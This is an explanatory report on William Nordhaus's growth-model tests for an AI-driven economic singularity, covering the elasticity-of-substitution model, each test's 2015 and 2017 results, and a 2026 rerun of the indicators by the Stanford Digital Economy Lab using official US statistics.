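# William Nordhaus's Tests for an Approaching Economic Singularity

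## The growth model behind the tests

William Nordhaus's singularity tests use ordinary economic statistics to check whether computing and artificial intelligence are about to push economic growth to extreme rates. Nordhaus, a Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, derived the tests from a small model of economic growth and ran them on US data. He concluded that such growth was not near.

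The work exists in three versions under one title. The first, Nordhaus (2015), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, is a working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in September 2015. Nordhaus replaced it with a revision dated January 2, 2017, and the final article appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. The list of tests and one point of theory (discussed below) changed between versions, so a result attributed to Nordhaus needs a year to identify its version. The model's simulation probably changed very little, since the data and code archive for the 2021 article contains a spreadsheet with the same name as the one used for the 2017 simulation.

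Economists have mostly worried that long-run growth will slow, because resources run out, populations age or the great inventions have all been made. Nordhaus examined the opposite idea, that growth will accelerate, and wrote that his 2015 paper was "not a tract for or against Singularity". He wanted a "running scoreboard" that would show whether the economy was stagnating, accelerating or growing steadily, and he invited anyone concerned about a singularity to rerun the tests as new data came in. In the introduction to the 2021 article, he wrote that the tests could give "early warning signs".

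The term "singularity" comes from outside economics. In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good imagined a machine clever enough to design better machines, which would design better ones still. Computer scientists later used "singularity" for the point where such a process leaves human intelligence behind. Nordhaus's economic singularity is a point after which output growth keeps accelerating. To put a date on it, he chose the year in which growth passes 20% a year. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years. A quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, compared with less than four years at 20%.

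### Why cheap computing is not enough

Nordhaus denied that the falling cost of computing, the usual starting point of arguments for a singularity, by itself implies anything about the growth of the whole economy. He estimated in 2017 that this cost fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. But consumers need food as well as information, and producers also need labour, energy and materials. Jones similarly notes that desktop computers now give each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive.

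The model's predictions depend on how easily information can replace other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of one input to another rises when the first input's relative price falls by 1%. Suppose computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If σ is 1.25, firms use about 1.25% more computing per hour of labour, so their spending on computing rises by about 0.25% relative to their spending on labour. If σ is 0.5, they use only about 0.5% more, and relative spending on computing falls. If σ is exactly 1, relative spending stays the same. An input that keeps getting cheaper therefore gradually takes up nearly all spending if σ is above 1, but its share shrinks toward zero if σ is below 1, however good the input has become. Nordhaus concludes that in the latter case progress in information technology will "eventually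 be irrelevant to the economy".

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and a leading economist, believed that computers would soon be able to do anything a man can do, yet he forecast no great acceleration in productivity. He took the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, to be nearly constant, and inferred that labour would receive almost all the gains. Nordhaus thought it was a mistake to assume a constant share. If computers can do whatever people do, σ should be high, so capital's share and economic growth should both rise.

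### Substitution by consumers

Consumers may do some of the substituting. The economist William Baumol described a "cost disease" in which industries with little productivity growth become relatively expensive, take a growing share of total spending, and slow overall growth. Nordhaus asked when the reverse would happen, a condition he named Baumol's "cost euphoria".

Nordhaus's example has two goods, information and handicrafts, which producers make from a single common input that grows at a rate independent of either industry. If productivity rises by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, the relative price of information falls by 10% a year. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts then grows at (σ − 1) times 10%, which is 2.5% a year if σ is 1.25. Nordhaus thought that US computers fitted this pattern rather well. They made up about 2.0% of consumption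 in 2000, and an elasticity of 1.25 would have raised that to 2.6% a decade later, which is almost exactly what happened. The shift had a tiny effect on the economy, raising the growth of total consumption from 1.20% to 1.26% a year in his calculation.

Growth could never become explosive either, because growth in total consumption is an average of the two industries' growth rates, weighted by spending, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. Even if households spent their entire budget on information, growth would level off at 10% a year. With σ below one, spending shifts towards handicrafts instead, and growth falls towards the rate in that industry. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) drew the general lesson from Baumol that essential things that are hard to improve may hold growth back.

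This is the point of theory on which the 2015 and 2017 versions differ. In 2015 Nordhaus wrote of a "demand-side Singularity", although his own example already included the ceiling. In 2017 he dropped the phrase and stated that unbounded growth can come only from the supply side.

### Substitution in production

The ceiling disappears when the thing that improves so fast is itself an input, and one that the economy can make more of. Nordhaus's supply-side model has a single product, which people can either consume or invest, and two inputs:

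Y = F(AK, L)

Y is output. L is labour, which grows at a constant rate n. K is the stock of information capital, meaning computers, communications equipment, software and similar assets. A is the productivity of each unit of that capital, and it grows at a constant and rapid rate h. AK is capital measured in efficiency units, so a computer that is twice as powerful counts as two. Nordhaus included all other inputs, such as ordinary buildings and machines, in L.

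People save a constant fraction s of output, and their savings become new capital. Leaving depreciation aside, the capital stock then grows at the rate sY/K. Now let α be the percentage by which output rises when AK rises by 1%. The growth of output is the growth of the two inputs, each weighted by its importance:

growth of Y = α(h + sY/K) + (1 − α)n

Economists cannot observe α directly, but under perfect competition it equals capital's share of income. Statistical agencies publish that share, so economists can check the theory against data. The economy's long-run path depends on how α changes as AK outgrows L, which in turn depends on σ.

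If the elasticity is below one, information capital's share of income tends to zero as that capital becomes more abundant, and so does the first term of the equation. Output eventually grows only at n, the growth rate of the workforce, so output per person stops growing even though computers keep improving at the rate h.

With an elasticity of exactly one (the "Cobb-Douglas" case), α is constant. Capital and output eventually grow at the same rate, and the equation gives steady growth of n + αh/(1 − α). If capital's share is 40%, the workforce is constant and computers improve by 10% a year, output grows by about 6.7% a year. That growth would be very fast by historical standards, but it would not accelerate.

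If the elasticity stays above one, α tends to one and labour drops out of the equation. Output becomes simply proportional to capital in efficiency units, Y = cAK for some constant c, and its growth rate becomes:

growth of Y = h + sY/K

If Y = cAK, then Y/K = cA, which grows at the same rate as A, h. Each unit of capital yields more output every year, so the same saving rate makes the capital stock grow faster each year, which in turn raises output further. In a hypothetical example where h is 10%, s is 20% and a year's output starts at half the capital stock, output initially grows at 10% plus 10%, or 20% a year. Because Y/K doubles about every seven years, growth reaches 30% after seven years, 50% after fourteen and 90% after twenty-one.

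The growth model differs from the consumer's case because the economy reinvests its output in the input that is improving. In the example of information and handicrafts, nobody could turn cheap information into more of the common input.

Earlier economic models had also produced explosive growth, notably Paul Romer's models of invention in the 1980s and 1990s, but they required increasing returns to research, which most economists found hard to accept. Nordhaus's model does not need that assumption. Its growth accelerates entirely because of the substitution, "even though the rate of innovation never changes", as the economist Robin Hanson put it in *Failed Singularity Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias.

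"Singularity" may not be the right word for this. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In "Type I" the growth rate rises without limit over time, while in "Type II" output becomes infinite at a finite date. Nordhaus's model is Type I, since both A and the growth rate are finite at every date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) remarks that Nordhaus did not draw this distinction. The omission matters little for a set of early warnings, because growth on either path would first pass 20% a year.

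### The simulation, and what happens to wages

The result surprised Nordhaus, so he checked numerically whether it was a mistake or would matter only in "distant millennia". He held labour constant, let A grow by 10% a year and set σ at 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. The 2015 and 2017 versions both report this run and the rule of thumb he drew from it, that growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%.

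The growth equation explains that pairing. With α at 0.8 and labour constant, output grows by 20% when AK grows by 25%, for instance when computers improve by 10% and the capital stock expands by 15%. A different saving rate would pair 80% with a different growth rate, so the rule is specific to this simulation. The simulation is also not a forecast of the American economy, because it applies a 10% rate of improvement to all capital. Nordhaus noted in 2017 that the singularity would take much longer to arrive if capital grew more slowly.

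In the simulation, labour's share of income falls towards zero, yet wages soar, rising by 200% a year in year 80. In Nordhaus's image, capital gets nearly all the cake, but the crumbs left for workers come from a mountain of cake that is growing at a phenomenal rate. In a model of this kind with a constant σ, wages grow 1/σ times as fast as output per worker (a result derived here, not in Nordhaus's text). With σ at 1.25, wages grow 80% as fast as output per worker, so every worker becomes rich even as labour's share shrinks.

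The favorable result for wages depends on treating all workers as alike. Nordhaus also considered an economy in which machines can replace unskilled workers perfectly but skilled workers only imperfectly. The unskilled wage then falls with the price of capital, and only skilled wages grow rapidly. He compared unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and for whom there is now almost no demand. In their literature review, Trammell and Korinek are more guarded about wages in general, which they say may rise or fall under full automation, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

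### How long the shift takes

How quickly could capital's share rise from an ordinary level to 80%? An appendix to the 2017 version contains the formula needed. Assume that σ is constant, that competition pays each input what it adds to output, and that technical progress improves only capital, as in the model. Then:

capital's share / labour's share = constant × (AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The ratio of the two shares therefore grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of AK/L, the amount of effective capital per worker. (The formula for consumers had σ − 1 alone because it started from prices; this one starts from quantities.)

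The following example is this report's calculation, not Nordhaus's. For capital's share to rise from 40% to 80%, the ratio of capital's share to labour's must rise sixfold, from two thirds to four. With σ at 1.25, the exponent on AK/L is one fifth, so AK/L must grow by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776. If AK/L grows by 12.5% a year, compounded continuously (say 10% from better computers and 2.5% from more capital per worker), this takes about 72 years.

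The closeness of this figure to the simulation's 70 years means little, because in the simulation the growth of capital speeds up along the way and the end point is a growth rate too large for the chart. The answer is sensitive to both the growth rate of AK/L and σ. If AK/L grows by 5% a year instead of 12.5%, the wait rises from 72 years to 179. With growth kept at 12.5%, the wait is 29 years if σ is 2, 158 years if σ is 1.1, and more than 1,400 years if σ is 1.01. Even an elasticity of 1.01 would eventually lead to a singularity if it lasted.

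## The tests one by one, and what they showed

Nordhaus turned the model's predictions into a list of tests in 2015 and revised the list in 2017. Five of the seven 2015 tests were negative, meaning that the data did not move as they would before a singularity. In 2017, four of the six tests were negative or ambiguous. The 2021 article has the same six tests as the 2017 revision, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a web page that follows some of them monthly.

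| Test | 2015 result | 2017 result | On the 2021 list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods that get cheaper | Negative | Negative, but no longer counted | No |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Negative | Yes |
| Capital share rises | Positive, about 100 years away | Positive, about 100 years away | Yes |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster | Negative | Dropped | No |
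| Capital-output ratio rises ever faster | Negative | Negative | Yes |
| Information capital's share of the capital stock rises | Positive, over 100 years away | Positive, over 100 years away | Yes |
| Wage growth rises | Negative | Dropped | No |
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceeds one | Not a test | Ambiguous | Yes |
| Measurement errors hide rapid productivity growth | Discussed, not counted | Negative | Yes |

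In the introduction to his 2021 article, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* reprints, Nordhaus's "tentative conclusion" was that the singularity is not near. The figures below come from the 2015 and 2017 versions. Some of the evidence in the published article was probably no newer, since the capital-stock spreadsheet in his data archive was last modified in June 2014, though the one on total factor productivity dates from September 2019.

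### Consumer spending

For the demand-side test, Nordhaus took US data on up to 90 categories of consumption since 1929 and compared changes in each category's share of spending with changes in its relative price. If consumers substitute readily, categories that get cheaper should gain share. Instead, a 1% fall in relative price went with an average fall of about 0.19% in the category's share. The effect on the growth of total consumption was tiny, about minus 0.1% a year. In a set of 12 well-measured categories, most of this effect came from gasoline.

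The results for the latest period, 1990 to 2013, pointed weakly the other way, and information goods showed no common pattern. The relative price of information equipment fell by 21% a year and its share of spending grew by 4.7% a year, but video equipment lost share even though it became 11% cheaper each year. This test matters little to whether a singularity is approaching, because shifts in consumer spending cannot make growth explosive.

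### Productivity, wages and the price of capital

Faster productivity growth is the model's central prediction. The 2015 version used official figures for US private business, in which total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with no upturn. Growth after 1990 was 0.03 percentage points lower than before, with a margin of error the same size. In 2017 Nordhaus used data going back to 1890 and found that productivity growth rose to a peak in the 1950s, then slowed, and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014.

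Nordhaus warned that productivity can speed up for many reasons, so a positive result would not identify a singularity. A negative result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ordinary fluctuations could easily hide a rise in productivity growth. Productivity growth is the part of output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain. In the growth equation it equals αh, where h is the rate at which computers improve. If α rises by half a percentage point a year and h is 10% a year, productivity growth rises by only 0.05 points a year, or half a point in a decade. The rise would be smaller still if statisticians already counted better computers as more capital.

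The 2015 version had two related tests. If a singularity is approaching, wages should grow faster and faster, but real hourly compensation grew by 1.8% a year from 1960 to 1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% from 2000 to 2013. The price of capital goods relative to wages should also fall faster and faster as information capital spreads through the economy, but it fell by 1.4% a year, then 1.5%, then 0.5% in nearly the same three periods.

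These two results are closely linked. The price of capital relative to wages falls either because capital gets cheaper or because wages rise. Between the second and third periods, the decline in this relative price slowed by 1.0 point and wage growth slowed by 0.9 points, so slower wage growth can account for nearly all of the slowdown in the price decline. Slower productivity growth tends to slow wage growth. A commenter in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly summarized the negative tests as "we aren't getting much more productive".

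### The capital-output ratio

Nordhaus expected the capital-output ratio to rise ever faster, because information capital grows quickly and makes up a growing share of the total. He used quality-adjusted capital stocks from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the US national accounts. For all private fixed assets, the ratio fell by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, by 1.2% a year in the 1990s and by 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. For information-processing equipment, it rose by 6.4%, 5.5% and 3.9% a year in the same three periods, so its growth slowed.

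In Nordhaus's own model, however, the capital-output ratio near a singularity would fall or stay flat rather than rise ever faster, depending on how statisticians counted capital. In the model's limit Y = cAK, so the ratio K/Y equals 1/(cA), which falls as computers improve. If capital is measured in efficiency units, the ratio is AK/Y, which equals 1/c, a constant.

The earlier stages do not fit the test well either. Suppose capital's share is 40%, the workforce is constant, computers improve by 10% a year and the capital stock grows by 2.5%. Output then grows by 5% a year, so the capital-output ratio falls by 2.5% a year in ordinary units and rises by 7.5% in efficiency units. In the earlier example with capital's share at 80%, the capital stock grows by 15% a year and output by 20%. The ratio then falls by 5% a year in ordinary units, and even in efficiency units, the more favorable measure,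 its growth slows from 7.5% to 5%.

Official statistics lie between the two measures, since they capture some improvements in quality and miss others. A slowly falling ratio is therefore compatible with the model, so this test should probably not count as evidence for or against a singularity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves the test out of its indicators for much the same reason. Some kinds of capital may accumulate before automation raises output much, but eventually each unit of capital would produce more and more.

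Robin Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, took the 2015 scorecard as a failure of the model because the data rejected four of its six supply-side predictions, with estimates of the opposite sign. He asked whether anyone could find a simple model of a singularity that fitted better. But one of the four is the capital-output ratio, and the other three (productivity, wages and capital prices) largely reflect a single slowdown, so the four results amount to much less than four independent rejections. Hanson also wrote that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital below one. Nordhaus's later work did not settle whether it is.

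### The capital share

The capital share test was one of the two with positive results. Nordhaus counted all income except labour compensation as capital income, and measured its share from 1948 for the whole economy and for non-farm businesses. Neither series had an upward trend before 2000. After that, the share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year in the whole economy and by 0.42 in non-farm businesses.

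Nordhaus extended the whole-economy trend in a straight line to 80%, the level that corresponds to 20% growth in his simulation. The trend reaches that level around 2100, plus or minus 20 years. His summary table gives "100 years" in both versions, but rising from 40% in 2015 to 80% at 0.47 points a year would take 85 years, so the table's figure looks like a loose rounding.

Extending the trend in a straight line gives a wait of 85 years. The model doesn't predict a straight line, but its formula for the ratio of the two shares gives a similar wait of about 92 years. The starting year of the trend makes a much bigger difference. From 1990 the whole-economy share rose by only 0.19 points a year, and at that pace it would take about 210 years to reach 80%, far outside Nordhaus's range.

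Nordhaus did not claim that computers contributed to the rise. His measure of capital income includes depreciation, mineral royalties and some self-employment income. He cited economists who suspected that much of the increase came from housing or faulty measurement, and he treated his estimates as an upper bound. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) mentions markups as another explanation. A firm with little competition can raise its prices further above its costs, and the extra profit counts as capital income even though no machine has become more productive.

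Housing cannot explain much of the trend in these data since 2000, because the non-farm business series excludes owner-occupied homes and still rose nearly as fast. Markups are harder to rule out, and they also undermine the test, which assumes perfect competition in order to equate capital's share of income with α.

Another mismatch is that the model's α covers only information capital, while the 40% in the data includes income from offices, factories and houses. By the model's definition, the economy was much further from 80% than the test suggests.

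### Information capital

The other positive test concerns the make-up of the capital stock, which should consist almost entirely of information capital as a singularity approaches. Nordhaus measured shares of the value of all private fixed assets at current prices:

| Share of private fixed assets | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| of which software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
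| of which research and development | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Information-processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| of which computers | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The growth after 1990 came entirely from intellectual property, while the share of computers fell, which surprised Nordhaus. More than half of the intellectual property was research and development. Some of that, such as a drug company's laboratory work, has little to do with the cheap computing that drives the model.

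Nordhaus projected the trend from 1960 to 2012 forward and found that information capital would not reach 80% of the capital stock within a century. How long it would take depends on how the trend is extended. The two main categories together grew from 4.6% of the capital stock to 10.1% in 52 years. If their share keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it reaches 80% about 137 years after 2012. If it gains the same number of percentage points each year, it takes more than 600 years. The 80% threshold comes from the simulation, where it is a share of income rather than of the capital stock.

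Despite these problems, the two positive results deserve more weight than they get in a simple count. In 2015 Nordhaus pointed out that the capital share and information capital's share both use current prices, so errors in adjusting for quality and inflation hardly affect them. He called these "perhaps the most useful" of the tests. Both were moving toward a singularity, though very slowly.

### The elasticity of substitution

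In 2017 Nordhaus added a test of whether the elasticity of substitution is above one, the condition on which everything else in the model depends. He used data on US non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2014. Capital per worker rose over the period, so if technical progress favoured neither input, a rise in capital's share relative to labour's would point to an elasticity above one. Assuming that progress was neutral in this way, he estimated the elasticity at 1.08. When he added a time trend to allow for progress that steadily favours one input, the estimate dropped to 0.66.

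The first estimate implies an eventual singularity and the second implies stagnation. A regression can't easily show which is right, because capital per worker and technology both change fairly steadily over time, so their effects are hard to separate. When Nordhaus allowed for errors that persist from one year to the next, neither estimate differed reliably from one. For 1965 to 2014 alone, the estimates were somewhat higher, at 1.19 and 0.83.

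The model gives a reason to prefer the lower estimates, because all its technical progress goes to capital. The time trend allows for this kind of bias, while the simpler regression rules it out. But the argument fails if the quality adjustments in the capital data already capture that progress. Earlier studies do not settle the question, since their estimates range from about 0.7 for US manufacturing to about 1.25 in a study of many countries. Nordhaus concluded that the data provide little if any evidence on it.

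Even an elasticity of substitution of 1.08 would imply a slow approach to a singularity. If effective capital per worker grew by 12.5% a year, as in the earlier example, capital's share of income would take more than 190 years to rise from 40% to 80%.

Nordhaus also calculated elasticities for information capital by comparing changes in each asset's share of the capital stock with changes in its relative price. Information-processing equipment had an elasticity of 1.57 for 1929 to 2015 but only 0.71 for 2000 to 2015. Software stayed above one in the later period, at 1.25. These figures measure how readily firms replace other capital with information capital, but the model depends on how readily they replace workers.

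*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* raises the more basic doubt that the elasticity may not be a stable feature of the economy, because machines, buildings and software do not always add up to one meaningful quantity of capital. Nordhaus himself saw no reason for the elasticity to stay constant.

### Mismeasurement

Official statistics might miss the acceleration. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that they failed to capture much of what Silicon Valley produced. Nordhaus discussed this objection in 2015 and made it the sixth test in 2017.

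Nordhaus estimated how much productivity growth the statistics could miss by underestimating improvements in information technology. In 2002 businesses bought 77% of this technology and consumers 23%. If statisticians underestimate improvements in the technology an airline buys, the airline seems to produce more from the same inputs, so the gain still appears in measured productivity. The statistics can miss gains only in the technology consumers buy, which amounted to about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus supposed that productivity growth in those products is understated by 10 percentage points a year, which he considered an upper bound, and concluded that the error in aggregate productivity growth would be 0.025% a year.

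That figure, which both versions contain, is ten times too small. An error of 10 points on 2.5% of the economy is 0.25 points a year. Nordhaus does the arithmetic correctly in a nearby calculation in the 2017 version, where he applies an error of 2 points a year to telephones and internet access, which make up 2.3% of consumer spending, and obtains 0.05 points.

The 2015 estimate for free internet services also seems too low. Nordhaus assumed that 245 million adults each spend 1.5 hours a day online, a third of it for personal purposes, and that each personal hour is worth $9 more than the activity it replaces. He estimated the total at about $135 billion a year, or 0.04 percentage points of annual growth since 1995. His assumptions give about $400 billion a year, or roughly 0.1 percentage points of annual growth.

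Missing growth of 0.25 percentage points a year equals a quarter of measured productivity growth, which was 1.0% a year, so Nordhaus was wrong to write that it "hardly makes a dent" in the slowdown. It is still far too small to amount to explosive growth, and the error could hide an acceleration only if it kept growing.

The 2017 version adds a more direct check. If information technology were improving much faster than the statistics show, productivity should have accelerated in the industries that use it. Nordhaus compared 1987–2000 with 2000–2014 and found no general acceleration. Of the 34 industries he listed, productivity growth rose in 14 and fell in 20. Productivity in computers and electronics grew unusually fast, averaging 7.6% a year over the whole period, but even there growth slowed from 11.0% to 4.5%. The check works only where statisticians can measure an industry's output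 well, as with steel or corn. Nordhaus conceded that it is much less reliable for finance and health care, where measured output might miss even a large gain from better computing.

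## Running the tests on 2026 data

Nordhaus invited others to rerun his tests, and a team at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab has done so every few weeks since June 2026. The lab launched its AI Economic Indicators on June 10, including a set of 12 US series called the Takeoff Tracker, which it soon renamed the Transformation Tracker. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist known for his work on information technology and productivity, directs the lab and runs the tracker with Connacher Murphy and Phil Trammell, who co-wrote the review of growth explosions discussed above. They use "transformation" to mean explosive growth driven by AI, which corresponds to Nordhaus's case of an elasticity above one.

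### What the tracker keeps, drops and adds

The lab keeps three of the six tests in the 2021 article: productivity growth, the capital share and information capital's share. It drops the capital-output ratio because the ratio could rise or fall before a singularity. It drops unmeasured productivity growth because nobody publishes regular estimates, though it hopes to fill that gap with GDP-B, its own project on the value of free goods. It drops the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret.

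The last omission matters most, because the whole model depends on the elasticity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which track employment at 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP, give some indirect evidence about the elasticity. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8% a year in occupations exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The declines are larger where people hand whole tasks to AI than where they work alongside it, as one would expect if AI were replacing workers.

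But this age group made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Some economists attribute the pattern among young workers to remote work instead. Employment figures alone are also not enough to calculate an elasticity, which requires knowing how much the relative price of AI and labour changed.

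The tracker adds seven series. Five are output growth, labour productivity growth, real interest rates, energy consumption growth and electricity generation growth. The other two are versions of the network-adjusted capital share, which is the share of spending on a good that goes to owners of capital throughout its supply chain.

Take a highly automated phone factory. Out of each dollar of sales, 40 cents go to its owners, 10 cents to its workers and 50 cents to a parts maker. Capital gets 80% of the income earned in the factory itself. If the parts maker pays 35 of its 50 cents in wages and keeps 15, however, capital gets only 55 cents of the original dollar. In general, for an industry i:

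sᵢ = kᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ sⱼ

Here sᵢ is the network-adjusted share, kᵢ is what the industry pays directly to capital per dollar of sales, and aᵢⱼ is what it spends on supplier j. Each supplier has its own share sⱼ, so the calculation covers the whole supply chain.

The lab treats a share of 100% as a fully self-replicating loop, in which machines make more machines without human labour. This is Nordhaus's Y = cAK for a single industry. One industry could reach 100% while the national capital share barely changed, so the lab tracks both electronics manufacturing and whichever sector has the highest share.

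### How the lab grades an indicator

Nordhaus judged most of his series by comparing averages for different periods. The lab has a formal procedure, which works as follows:

1. Fit a straight-line trend to each series up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. Deviations from the trend may persist from one period to the next.
2. Simulate many artificial histories from the fitted trend and refit the model to each, to allow for errors in estimating it.
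3. Simulate the years after 2019 on the assumption that the trend stopped in 2010 and the series has since fluctuated around its 2010 level.
4. Compare the actual value, averaged over a year, with the simulated range. At or above the 95th percentile it counts as strong evidence of transformation, from the 80th to the 95th as mild evidence, and at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence. Anything else is neutral.

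The third step matters most. Suppose a share has risen by 0.4 percentage points a year for decades, and its deviations from trend have a standard deviation of 2 points. The 95th percentile is about 3.3 points above the 2010 level. At its old rate of growth, the share passes that threshold in a little over eight years, so the series earns a grade of "strong" even though its growth hasn't accelerated.

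The lab chose this because it wanted persistent trends to count as evidence. For the capital share, the choice has some support in Nordhaus's model. Before fitting the trend, the lab converts each share p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which for the capital share is the logarithm of capital's share divided by labour's. The model predicts that this measure rises in a straight line, with no acceleration, as long as the elasticity and the growth of effective capital per worker stay constant. However, the grade doesn't account for how far away 80% is, so a trend that would take a century to reach it can earn the same "strong" as one that would take a decade.

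### The grades in July 2026

On July 1, 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab graded two indicators as strong evidence, four as mild, six as neutral and none as contradictory. The lab promises monthly updates, but its page still showed these grades in late August.

| Indicator | Grade | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Software and R&D, share of private nonresidential fixed assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
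| Information-processing equipment, share of nonresidential equipment | Mild | Back to its level of the early 2000s |
| Software, share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Real interest rate, 10 years | Mild | Elevated |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Near average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
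| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest sector | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral | Near average |

Only the interest rate changed from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's June version, moving up from neutral. In both months, the lab found no decisive evidence of transformation.

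Six of the 12 indicators pass the 80th percentile. If the indicators were independent and just fluctuated around their 2010 levels, about 2.4 would pass by chance, and six or more would pass only about 2% of the time. But the indicators are not independent, since three describe information capital and two describe energy. The two strong grades also went to series that the lab describes as continuing their historical trends. Without those two, four of the remaining ten pass, and four or more would pass by chance about one time in eight.

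The pattern is close to the one Nordhaus found in 2015. The capital share and information capital again point towards a singularity, and productivity growth again does not. The information-capital result is weaker than its one "strong" and two "mild" grades suggest. The "strong" grade is for software and R&D combined, which includes laboratory work that has little to do with computing. The equipment share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has only now returned to its 2000 level, so it has made no net gain in a quarter of a century, even though computers became cheaper.

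The flat network-adjusted shares are perhaps the most informative of the new results. High profit margins can raise these shares, just as they raise the national capital share, but even so, no industry has moved closer to running without labour.

### Productivity and capital in the official figures

Total factor productivity in the US private non-farm business sector grew 0.8% in 2025, down from 1.5% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (March 2026). It grew an average of 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6% from 2007 to 2019.

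That looks like a small acceleration, about the size the model predicts for a slow approach. In the earlier example, productivity growth rose by 0.05 points a year, or 0.45 points over the nine years between the midpoints of the two periods, and the actual rise was 0.4. But 1.0% is below the 1.3% average that Nordhaus reported for private business from 1949 to 2014, so a partial recovery from a bad decade explains the figures equally well.

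Capital input grew by 2.7% in 2025 and output by 2.6%, so the capital-output ratio hardly changed by this measure. The agency's breakdown by type of capital stops in 2024, when intellectual property, mainly R&D and software, accounted for 1.6 points of the 2.7% growth in capital input. Information-processing equipment added only 0.3 points, and its contribution had shrunk for two years in a row.

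### Labour's share and real wages

Labour's share of income has moved more sharply. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on November 5, workers received 53.0% of non-farm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47.0% is roughly what Nordhaus called the capital share.

One can calculate labour's share from the price and cost indexes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' September release. It was about 56.5% in 2017, 54.5% in 2025 and 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. It has therefore fallen by an average of about 0.42 percentage points a year since 2017, the same pace that Nordhaus measured for non-farm businesses after 2000. At that pace, capital's share would take another 79 years to reach 80%.

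In the year to the second quarter of 2026, however, labour's share fell by about 1.9 points, and at that rate the wait would be only 17 years. Wider profit margins fit the data better than a wave of automation does. Hourly pay rose by 3.7% over that year, but the price of what businesses produced rose by 5.0%, so an hour of work cost firms about 1.2% less in terms of their own output. In Nordhaus's simulation, by contrast, wages soar as labour's share falls. Productivity grew at an ordinary 2.2%, while profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations jumped by 17.8%.

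The November release revised the data back to 2021 and raised the estimate of pay growth in the second quarter, so the true fall in labour's share was probably somewhat smaller. A change over a few quarters is weak evidence anyway, because an annual revision can alter it noticeably.

Real wages are one of the two tests that Nordhaus dropped after 2015. Adjusted for consumer prices, hourly compensation rose 0.1% in 2023, 2.2% in 2024 and 1.4% in 2025, and 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth averaged 1.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, almost the same as the 1.1% that Nordhaus reported for 2000 to 2013, so this test remains negative.

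### The price and volume of computer investment

The other dropped test concerns the price of capital goods, which should fall ever faster relative to wages. Some of the most important of these prices are now rising. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, describes a sharp rise in spending on data centres and on the chips and other equipment inside them. Demand has exceeded production capacity, and the prices of memory chips and some other inputs have surged. Software prices have also risen, and together these increases have raised headline inflation.

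This result is negative, but the test could also turn negative at the start of an acceleration, because a rush to build information capital would push up prices until suppliers caught up.

The model also requires prices for capital in efficiency units, which chip prices don't measure. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year. A chip that costs the same as last year can then do three times as much AI work, but an index of chip prices leaves out this gain. They also suspect that software prices rose partly because the products now include AI features, in which case some of the increase reflects better quality. The surge in chip prices is therefore poor evidence that information capital has stopped getting cheaper per efficiency unit.

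### Did productivity take off in 2025?

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that a productivity take-off from AI had become visible. He estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, disputed his argument.

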